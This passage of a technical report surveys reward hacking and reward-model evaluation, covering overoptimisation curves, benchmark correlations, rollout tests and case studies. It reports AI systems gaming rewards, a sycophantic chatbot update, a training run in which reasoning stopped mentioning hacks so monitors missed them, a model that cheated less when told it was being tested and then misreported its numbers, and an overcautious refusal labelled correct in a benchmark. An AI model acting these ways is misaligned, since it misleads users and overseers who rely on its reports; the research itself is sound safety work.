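The constant a describes the early gains, and b measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce them. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The best-of-n formula, chosen from data up to n = 1,000, also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

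Random noise alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation would raise the true reward by less than the proxy score, but would never lower it. Gao and colleagues mainly blame situations outside the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but no better beyond a certain length.

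Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. Weak evidence also suggested that proxies with the same held-out error withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size, so an ordinary test has some value. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings. The main limitation is that the gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

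Later work shows that the curve can take other shapes. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under common assumptions, the true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) reports that, in simulated control, picking the top-scoring policy from 32 candidates instead of 8 raised regret from 0.047 to 0.083 for a walking robot but lowered it from 0.0011 to 0.0001 for a running one.

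More data moves the peak, but slowly. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond K ≈ log M, further optimisation risks doing harm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, this formula fitted the peak rewards far better than growth in proportion to M or √M. It was barely distinguishable from growth in proportion to log M for the smallest proxy, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

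The location of the errors also matters. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors among the highest-scoring answers dominate the result. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the penalty weight β is 0.1, the optimised policy takes 63% of its answers from the top tenth. A reward model that ranks this tenth correctly can misjudge most of the rest and still give good results. But this assumes the top tenth by score contains the best answers, so a dangerous answer with a high score does the most damage.

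Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, demonstrate this in a medical task. They trained a language model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, with another language model judging the notes' completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a pulse rate that nobody had mentioned. Before training, only 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. The researchers had a stronger model label eight notes and used the labels to correct the judge's instructions. When the eight notes came from the untrained model, the correction missed the fault, and training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs to 19.8%. When the eight came mostly from the kind of notes that training against the judge would produce, with extra weight on rare outputs, the share fell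 to 1.0%. No physicians reviewed the notes, but the difference is large.

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the optimised policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated this for four rounds with small language models and simulated labels. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, especially when they kept the data from all earlier rounds. Gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover, so restarting from the original model was more reliable.

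### Supervised models have moving data too

Supervised models' data can also change, and a fair comparison with reward models has to account for this. Hospitals buy new scanners, spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters, and attackers alter images to fool classifiers. A prediction can even change the outcome it predicts, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call performative prediction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes default more likely. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives a medical example, in which a forecast of heart disease can lead to treatment that prevents it.

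One remaining difference is that patients' reactions to a forecast may make it more or less accurate, while a policy's training always moves towards high scores, where overestimates are most common. Spammers do something similar, but they usually have to guess how the filter scores a message, while a learning algorithm gets the exact score of every attempt.

The labels also come from different sources. The lender eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid and can then apply the usual remedy, retraining its model on the results. Retraining a reward model requires people to judge the new behaviour, so if they still believe that the robotic hand is holding the ball, the new labels will repeat the error.

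Developers of reward models have one advantage, because they can run the optimisation before release and label what it produces, whereas nobody can test a spam filter on next year's spam. For a car or a surgical robot, they would have to run it in a simulator, and any fault that the simulator doesn't reproduce would stay hidden.

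## Do reward model benchmarks predict how the trained system behaves?

Developers who need a reward model for a language model can train their own or download a published one. The quickest check is a public benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and labelled answers on which anyone can measure ranking accuracy. Worst-case theory does not guarantee that a reward model with a high score will produce a good policy. Since 2025, several groups have tried to determine empirically whether it usually does.

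### How RewardBench 2 works

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real conversations with chatbots. Nearly every prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones. A reward model passes if it gives the right answer the highest score, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The table shows how the best model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of open reward models, scored in each of the six domains.

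| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | Best Skywork model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | 87.9% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 67.8% |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the correct result | 83.1% |
| Safety | 450 | It handles a potentially harmful request properly | 97.3% |
| Focus | 495 | It stays on the topic | 99.2% |
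| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | 83.9% |

The Ties domain tests the gaps between scores as well as their order. For the prompt "Name a colour of the rainbow", a reward model should score red and green above brown, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the right ones. Scores of 5, 4 and 2 for red, green and brown pass. Scores of 9, 4 and 2 have the same order but fail, and training on them would push a policy more strongly towards always saying red than away from brown.

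The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, which is 86.5% for the Skywork model. The best model in Malik and colleagues' table, from the same family, scores 84.1%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* database, which covers 188 models, does not list the benchmark as saturated.

### Picking answers and training a policy

A ranking test closely matches best-of-n sampling, which uses only the highest-scoring answer. Malik and colleagues had an open chat model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and had each of 113 reward models pick one. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

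Reinforcement learning demands more of a reward model, because it changes the policy and uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Malik and colleagues trained the same chat model against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Before training, the chat model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Training against reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a model trained directly on the same preferences without a reward model. The benchmark scores could therefore be used to identify poor reward models but not to rank the decent ones.

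Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse and often brought no improvement. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different model from the policy, though both started from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Less closely related pairs might do even worse, but the experiment didn't include reward models that split text into different units from the policy. Reward models also did worse if their training prompts differed from those used in the reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top model's training recipe to their own base model and prompts instead of downloading the finished model.

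A smaller experiment in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Three reward models, with RewardBench 2 scores of 66.5, 65.6 and 62.9, were each used to train one policy. The policies scored 71.5, 74.8 and 73.6 respectively on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, so the reward model with the highest benchmark score produced the weakest policy. Three models are too few to establish a pattern.

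Benchmark scores can also fail to predict how well a reward model works in best-of-n sampling. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes two reward models for images and text that scored 59.7% and 60.3% on one benchmark. On a second benchmark, the first model was 6.6 points better at reasoning, and the second was 6.4 points better at detecting hallucinations. Which one picks better answers depends on the mistakes the policy tends to make.

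### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

Part of the explanation is that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a drug dose correctly about half the time and vaguely about half the time, but recommends an overdose once in a million answers. Two reward models score the answers as follows.

| Answer | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
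|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| Vague | 0.49 | 0.1 |
| Overdose | -1 | 1 |

Model 1 orders all three pairs correctly, and model 2 only one of the three. In the simplest setting, reinforcement learning changes the logit of an answer y, the number that determines its probability, at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) - V)

where π(y) is the current probability of the answer, r(y) is its score and V is the policy's average score, here about 0.5 under both models. The logit of the correct answer therefore grows at 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 under model 1 and at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 under model 2, which is 40 times as fast. Model 1 uses up nearly all of its range on a mistake that the chatbot almost never makes.

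Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers. It is 0.0001 for model 1 and 0.16 for model 2. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, whether proxy or true, is at least of order

variance^(-1/3)

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. The comparison only makes sense for reward models on a common scale, since multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that gets almost every pair wrong. In their experiments, with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy with high variance sometimes led to better results than training on the true reward itself.

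The variance depends on the policy. A chatbot that often recommended overdoses would get a strong signal from model 1. So the best reward model for one policy can be a poor one for another. This may partly explain why reward models built on a different model from the policy did badly in Malik and colleagues' experiment.

Most people would prefer model 1 in a hospital, because learning slowly is less dangerous than giving the highest score to the overdose, as model 2 does. How much model 2's error matters depends on whether the system ever tries the overdose during training.

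### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on training. Harmful errors lead to reward hacking or slow the rise of the true reward. An error is usually benign if the wrongly scored answer still scores below the policy's average, because training then makes the answer less likely. It is also benign if the policy rarely gives the answer, as with the overdose.

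An error in the reward model can even make the true reward rise faster. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer (true reward 0.5) half the time, a useless one (0) 49% of the time and an excellent one (1) 1% of the time. Its average reward is 0.26. By the formula above, the mediocre answer's logit grows at 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 and the excellent one's at only 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074, so the policy shifts towards the mediocre answer and can keep favouring it for a very long time. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer's logit grows. This error would still lower the reward model's ranking accuracy. It is beneficial only in the sense that the true reward rises faster, however. If the mediocre answer is a cautious refusal, scoring it too low removes a fairly safe behaviour that the policy could have settled on.

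The result on rare answers has a condition that matters for safety. Suppose the proxy and the true reward differ only on a set of answers Z, by at most Δ. Shang and colleagues compare a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on the true reward, both from the same starting point. Up to training time T, the two policies' probabilities for any set of answers differ by at most ε, provided that the starting policy gives answers in Z with a probability of at most

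2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T))

Here B is the length of the longest vector that the policy uses to represent an answer, and T is roughly the number of training steps times the step size. If B = 1, ε = 0.01 and Δ = 2 (the largest possible error when rewards run from -1 to 1), the answers in Z can have a starting probability of at most about one in 2 million for T = 1 and one in 49 billion for T = 2. Each further unit of T lowers this limit by a factor of 22,000.

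This is compatible with the error-regret mismatch described in the previous section. The worst-case theory concerns the policy that is optimal under the reward model, however long training takes to reach it. Shang and colleagues consider a policy after limited training, when it may not yet have found the overrated answer. To rely on their result, a developer would have to know how rare the dangerous answers are at the start, stop training in time, and use a much smaller ε, since 0.01 still permits a dangerous answer once in 100 times. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so longer training may be harmless too. The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients.

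Shang and colleagues also developed versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to errors likely to harm training. Across three families of language models, these versions usually predicted the result of reinforcement learning better than plain accuracy did, but their correlation with the result was sometimes still weak.

### Correlations reported in 2026

Three other benchmark papers measured the link between benchmark scores and results. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models that write out reasons before choosing an answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models recognise what a particular user wants, and *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers counselling. The table shows their results beside those of RewardBench 2. The first three rows give ordinary correlations and the others give rank correlations.

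| Benchmark score | Reward models | Use | Measure of the result | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven standard tests | 0.87 |
| R-Align, correct choice | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight standard tests | 0.37 |
| R-Align, correct choice and reason | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight standard tests | 0.95 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 6 | Best-of-16 | A language model applying the user's criteria | 0.26 |
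| Personalized RewardBench | 6 | Reinforcement learning | A language model applying the user's criteria | 0.37 |
| PRMB | 9 | Best-of-16 | Similarity to a counsellor's reply | 0.70 |

Lai and colleagues compared two reward models with almost the same accuracy on the HelpSteer3 dataset, 74.1% and 74.7%. A policy trained against the first kept improving, while a policy trained against the second collapsed even as its reward kept rising. When the second model chose the right answer, its reason was wrong 59% of the time, compared with 40% for the first. For example, when someone's presentation has gone badly, a reward model might correctly prefer the sympathetic reply, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy trained on that judgement could learn to use bullet points rather than to be sympathetic.

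The correlations in the table are for HelpSteer3, and two other datasets gave a similar contrast. The idea is plausible, but the figure of 0.95 needs caution. The seven reward models had accuracies between about 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect. With so few models, a correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true value from about -0.5 to 0.9. Lai and colleagues had trained two of the seven to give good reasons. The same language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote or compiled the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

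Their RewardBench 2 scores of around 90% are not comparable with the official ones, because they split each prompt into three pairs. If a model gets each pair right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it would pick the right answer out of four only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time.

In Personalized RewardBench, both answers in a pair are good by general standards, but only one meets the user's own criteria. The best reward model chose correctly in at most 76% of cases in any domain. Ma, Gao and colleagues call the benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. Its rank correlations with policy performance were 0.26 and 0.37, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two rival benchmarks. But with six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The paper's narrow confidence intervals are for each model's accuracy, not for the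 correlation. The policy also had only half a billion parameters.

For best-of-n sampling, PRMB's correlation of 0.70 is well above Personalized RewardBench's 0.26. But RewardBench 2 reached 0.63 on the same counselling task, and nine models are too few to show a real difference between the two. Zhou and colleagues measured outcomes by how closely the wording of a reply matched a counsellor's actual reply, which they acknowledge does not fully capture whether a reply is suitable therapy. They did not train any system with reinforcement learning.

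### What does a high safety score show?

A score of 96.7% on the safety part of RewardBench 2 means about 15 errors in 450 requests. The policy will get mostly good guidance if those errors are scattered at random. But if all 15 are on requests disguised as fiction, the reward model may favour harmful answers whenever a request takes that form, even though the score is the same. The policy would then learn to comply with such requests, and users who wanted harmful answers would soon find out. Kinds of requests that the benchmark doesn't include have no effect on the score. Even a perfect score would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.7% on requests of the same kinds in the same proportions.

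The format makes the test easier than it sounds. Malik and colleagues combined one answer that declines the request with three that comply, so a reward model that prefers refusals would do very well. A policy trained on it might refuse harmless requests too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six doubtful items in the safety part, the fewest of any domain. In one of them, the answer labeled correct refuses to write a *Game of Thrones* episode script on copyright grounds, and an answer labeled wrong offers a harmless outline. The six items are 1.3% of the safety part, but a model that scores 97.3% makes only 12 errors, so label mistakes could account for a good part of those errors.

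A reward model's overall score can also rise while its safety score falls. *VERA* (2026) adapted a language model with 14 billion parameters to judge answers, using general preference data not focused on safety. The model's average on RewardBench 2 rose from 67.1% to 67.4%, but its safety score fell from 81.1% to 57.3%. A developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the version with the lower safety score.

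The counselling results show that a reward model can score well on safety and still do poorly on a different kind of harm. Zhou and colleagues took real or simulated counselling sessions and had language models write replies with subtle faults, such as devaluing the client or causing a loss of hope. Three licensed practitioners preferred the original reply in 86% to 94% of a sample of pairs. The reward model that ranked first in Malik and colleagues' table, with 96.7% on safety, picked the original from five replies only 46% of the time, where guessing would give 20%, and came 14th out of 16 models overall. The models Zhou and colleagues examined most closely were better at spotting open misconduct by the therapist than harm that builds up over several sessions, which patients and supervisors are also slower to notice.

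### Separate models for harm

A single reward model has to trade helpfulness against harm within one score. The alternative is to train a second model, called a cost model, to score only harm. This is the language-model version of the constrained problem described earlier for driving. In the best-known design, Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024), people judge which of two answers is more harmful and whether each is harmful at all. Training then maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below zero.

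The second type of label is needed because comparisons fix only the differences between scores, as with any Bradley–Terry model. Costs of 1 and -1 rank two answers in the same order as costs of 3 and 1, but only the first pair makes one of the answers acceptable. Testers therefore have to check both how well a cost model ranks harmful answers and how often it scores them below zero. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) provides some evidence that these are separate abilities. Extra training data graded by severity accounted for most of its model's improvement in ranking violations, but not for the improvement in classifying them. The model ranked violations much more accurately than the alternatives, but it was the only one trained to rank, and some of the test pairs came from the same procedure as its training data.

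Human labels for harm may be more consistent than labels for overall quality, which would favour a separate model for harm. In one dataset that *Diffusion Reward Models* analyses, people gave opposite verdicts on overall quality for 46% of pairs, but agreed completely about harmlessness for 87%. Some of that agreement may come from pairs in which neither answer was harmful.

Current models have difficulty judging harm. A reward model from the same paper ordered 74% of pairs correctly for harmlessness but found the best of several answers only 61% of the time. When it abstained on the 30% of cases where it was least certain, its accuracy at finding the best answer rose to 68%. A developer could send the uncertain cases to human reviewers, although that is easier when checking finished answers than during reinforcement learning, which may need millions of scores.

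*RUBAS* (2026), a study of agents that operate software tools, includes a comparison method with a simpler signal. A safety classifier scores each run +1 or -1, and the agent is trained on this score plus a reward for completing the task. A minor lapse therefore gets the same penalty as a disaster. A graded cost avoids this, but a limit on the average cost still permits rare severe harm, as it does in driving. Negative costs make this worse, because nine answers at -1 offset one at 9.

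## What does a trained policy reveal about its reward?

In the rollout method, engineers train a policy on a reward and watch what it does. They need neither a true reward nor a list of suspected faults, and they can find loopholes that nobody thought to look for. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies for an Atari game under a reward for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some policies earned a high reward without flying anywhere, by exploiting a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on. Reading the reward would not have revealed this, because the bug was in the simulator.

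### What the test costs

Finding out what policy a reward produces takes at least one training run. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares systems that automate the whole design cycle. A language model writes several candidate rewards as code, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the system scores the policies and has the language model revise the rewards. In one round on a simulated button-pressing task, eight candidates passed the checks for coding errors, and the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

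The study compared six published methods on simulated robot tasks. A search usually trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds. The 93 searches for the walking and crawling tasks took about 2,200 hours on H200 graphics processors, or roughly 24 hours each. That is practical for a simulated robot, but nobody could train 40 policies with untested rewards by trying them out on patients.

Training results depend partly on luck, so comparing rewards takes repeated runs. Suppose a sound reward produces a good policy in 60% of training runs and a flawed one in 30%. With one run each, the sound reward comes out ahead only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, and most of the other cases are ties. With five runs each, it comes out ahead about 75% of the time. The study repeated every search five or ten times per task, but most of the six methods were still hard to tell apart, and only four of the 30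 design choices it examined clearly helped.

A screen that takes little compute would make many of these training runs unnecessary. The study checked whether each candidate reward scored a scripted expert above a random policy, but this rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, probably because random behaviour is too easy to beat. The comparison between a crashed car and a parked one takes no more compute, and it flagged seven of nine published driving rewards.

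### Is the reward at fault, or the learner?

One of the four helpful choices was to judge each reward by the version of the policy that scored highest under it, rather than the final version. Policies sometimes get worse late in training, and an evaluator who tested the final version would mistake that decline for a flaw in the reward.

A weak learner can also make a bad reward look safe by failing to find the loophole. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes such exploits to how people specified the task, not to a flaw in the algorithm. By the standards of algorithm design, finding them is a success. A good result with a strong learner, on the other hand, may reveal little about which reward was better. For its manipulation tasks, the *Bird's-Eye View* study deliberately used a modest learning algorithm because a stronger one solves several of them under almost any reasonable reward.

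Tuning a reward by trial and error, which one of the eight sanity checks flags, can produce a reward that suits only the designer's own learner. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes how experts search by hand for a reward that improves performance on the real task and also helps the algorithm learn faster. It calls the danger overfitting, which usually means that a model fits its training data too closely to work well on other data.

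Suppose a robot arm receives 0.1 for every step its hand is near a cup and 5 for lifting the cup, which ends the task. With a discount of 0.9, hovering near the cup forever is worth 0.1 / (1 - 0.9) = 1, so the arm lifts the cup and the reward looks fine. A colleague then reuses the reward with a discount of 0.99, which many algorithms handle well. Hovering is now worth 0.1 / (1 - 0.99) = 10, so the best policy never lifts the cup. The reward had this fault from the start, but it didn't show at the lower discount. Training again with a different algorithm and discount would be a fairly easy way to look for such faults.

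A good policy is only weak evidence that the reward is close to the intended goal. The *Bird's-Eye View* study measured the EPIC distance between the rewards that four of the methods found and the reward built into each task. On the manipulation tasks, the policies improved over five rounds while the rewards moved slightly further from the built-in ones. The correlation between distance and benchmark score was -0.08 on those tasks and 0.08 on simpler movement tasks. The built-in rewards also have faults, so some distance from them may be harmless. But rewards that differ this much could rank imperfect policies differently, and watching one successful policy would not reveal that difference.

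### More capable learners

Pan and colleagues studied how the result of the test changes as the learner improves. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulations: traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, and an Atari game. They then trained policies whose networks differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation, and scored them by a true reward they had also written. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the proxies but not for the other four.

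| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Sudden fall in true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes |
| Pandemic | No political cost | Yes |
| Insulin | No cost of treatment | No |

The second traffic proxy produced a sudden fall. The policy controls cars that join a busy highway from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, but larger networks learned to stop on the ramp.

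As an invented example, suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with 2,700 metres to go. If the ramp car merges, all 20 travel at 27 metres per second and take 100 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 30 metres per second and take 90 seconds, while the stopped car is still on the ramp when the simulation ends at 600 seconds. Stopping raises the average speed, which is the proxy, from 27 to 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5 metres per second, but it also raises the average commute from 100 to (19 × 90 + 600) / 20 = 115.5 seconds. A network too small to discover this strategy would not have revealed the flaw in the proxy.

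In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept intensive care use and average restrictions low, but the public had to accept strict rules before there was much visible illness. The true reward fell because it penalized the political damage from these early rules. Someone who cared only about health and the economy might well prefer the larger network's policy, so this case is less clear-cut than the stopped car.

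Capability also depends on training time and the precision of the controls, not only on network size. Finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward in traffic, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the Atari game, a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but training on it for longer eventually lowered the true reward. A reward that passes with one learner therefore needs retesting when the network, the training time or the precision of the controls changes. Testing a few sizes and extending the trend isn't enough, because the true reward can fall suddenly with little warning. Pan and colleagues suggest comparing each new policy with a trusted one of moderate ability and flagging it if its behaviour looks aberrant, and they offer some simple detectors as a starting point.

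### A good proxy until someone optimises it

In most of these cases, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds a definition of reward hacking on this observation. It starts from a reference policy π₀, such as typical human driving. Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy. The proxy is r-correlated if

corr(R̃(s, a), R(s, a)) = r, with r > 0

where the correlation runs over the states s and actions a that π₀ produces. A policy π trained on the proxy is then reward hacking if

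J_R(π) < J_R(π₀)

where J_R is the expected true return. In other words, optimising a proxy that looked reasonable has left people worse off than the reference policy did. Among human drivers, higher average speed does go with shorter commutes, so speed is a correlated proxy, and the car that stops on the ramp is hacking it.

A high correlation still leaves a lot of room for this. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy can then be written as

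R̃ = rR + √(1 - r²) × Z

where Z is the part of the proxy that has no correlation with the true reward. For r = 0.95, the weight on Z is 0.31. If a new policy finds a situation where Z is 10, it gains 3.1 on the proxy, which more than makes up for a true reward 3 standard deviations below average (0.95 × 3 = 2.85). The reference policy may almost never produce such a situation, so data recorded under it would give no warning. The same holds for learned rewards. *Correlated Proxies* notes that a reward model that generalises well to new data from the same policy should meet the definition of a correlated proxy, and a reward model can do that and still be open to hacking.

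The definition sets a clear threshold, but the threshold depends on the choice of reference. If the reference is typical human drivers, a driving policy that exploits a loophole but still does better than they do would not count as hacking. The same is true of a policy that does better on average but occasionally causes a disaster. A badly trained policy could also fall below the threshold without exploiting anything, so testers should check that its proxy return went up. This report uses the broader meaning given earlier.

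### What people see when they watch

Evaluating a reward from rollouts also requires a way to judge them, and human ratings don't always match benchmark scores. In the *Bird's-Eye View* study, two authors rated 257 clips of trained policies for how fully the robot completed its task. On ten simple manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer, the rank correlation between their ratings and the benchmark scores was 0.78. It was 0.36 (95% interval 0 to 0.76) on tasks that assist a person, such as feeding or brushing teeth, and 0.26 on walking and crawling.

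The assistive robots looked better than they were. Human ratings averaged 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, against a benchmark average of 0.24. The arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching its target. Force is even harder to see. The itch-scratching robot described earlier applied 3 kilonewtons, equal to the weight of about 300 kilograms. It scored well on the task's built-in reward but poorly on the benchmark's separate reward for human preferences. A team with only the built-in reward and a video could have approved this policy, but the record of contact forces would have led them to reject it.

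Walking and crawling had the opposite problem. The built-in reward for walking multiplies terms for upright posture, speed and low effort, but doesn't require the agent to take steps. The nine high-scoring policies mentioned earlier all looked unnatural to the raters, so watching them immediately revealed a flaw that the score didn't reflect.

These figures are rough because there were only two raters, and both knew the purpose of the study. The raters also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). This matters little for the walking robots, which received the lowest possible naturalness rating 70 times out of 73, but it matters for subtler behaviour.

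Some of the automated systems replace the human viewer with a model that interprets images. On high-scoring policies, the study's model judge differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42, almost twice its usual difference, while the human raters' difference stayed near 0.23 throughout. The benchmark may account for part of the larger difference, since it gave some policies high scores they didn't deserve. Even so, a judge that becomes less reliable as policies improve is poorly suited to choosing among the best candidates.

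### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

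A small change in the weights of the reward signals can change which answer training favours. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 0.5 lower on user ratings. If user ratings make up a quarter of the total, the frank answer leads by 0.75 × 0.2 - 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.025. If they make up a third, the flattering answer leads by 0.033, and training will favour it.

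The update passed OpenAI's offline tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. A small share of real users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release the update based on the other results.

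The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had just gone into the reward. A policy trained to please raters will tend to do well when raters grade it, whether or not its answers are good for them. OpenAI needed to test the new reward signal with a measure that the signal had not influenced, and the expert testers' unease was the closest thing it had.

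Two days of ordinary use exposed the problem. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The company has since committed to blocking releases over such problems, even when the metrics look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. Release can serve as the last test of a chatbot, with some harm to users, but testing a surgical robot or a car this way could kill someone.

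### Google's training on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses an existing small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when the reward also depends on this written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from the report showing that features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common during the run, and that the share of hacks the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning did not mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning,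 so anyone who monitored the run by reading the reasoning would have thought it was going well.

Examining the solutions exposed the flaw, as did comparing the run with a similar one in which the reward was computed without the reasoning. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training on the reasoning made the model in the first run stop mentioning it. These are only two small runs, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

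Punishing the hacks that a monitor detects can also teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and proposes an alternative. When the monitor flags a hack, training changes only a designated set of the model's parameters, which the developers delete after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this also removed hacks that the monitors could not detect.

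### Policies that respond to the test

The rollout method assumes that a policy behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. A car's policy probably will, unless the test track looks different from a road, but a language model can tell from its prompt that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher gave Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's models, a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

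The researcher describes the work as tentative, and the comparison covers a single artificial task. The same tests also showed that a model's account of its work can mislead someone who judges a reward by watching. When the automatic grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, the researcher at first suspected a bug in the grader because the model's account was so plausible, but the code contained different numbers from the ones the model had reported.

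Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested by running the same task with and without signs that it is a test. They can avoid being misled by the model's description of its work by checking the work first. Neither step catches a failure too rare to occur in the runs they watch, so finding such failures requires a deliberate search.

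## How are failures found when they are rare?

Suppose a policy fails with probability p on each run, independently of its other runs. The chance that n runs pass without a failure is (1 - p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(-np) when p is small. At np = 3 this chance is about 5%. After n runs without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

p < 3/n

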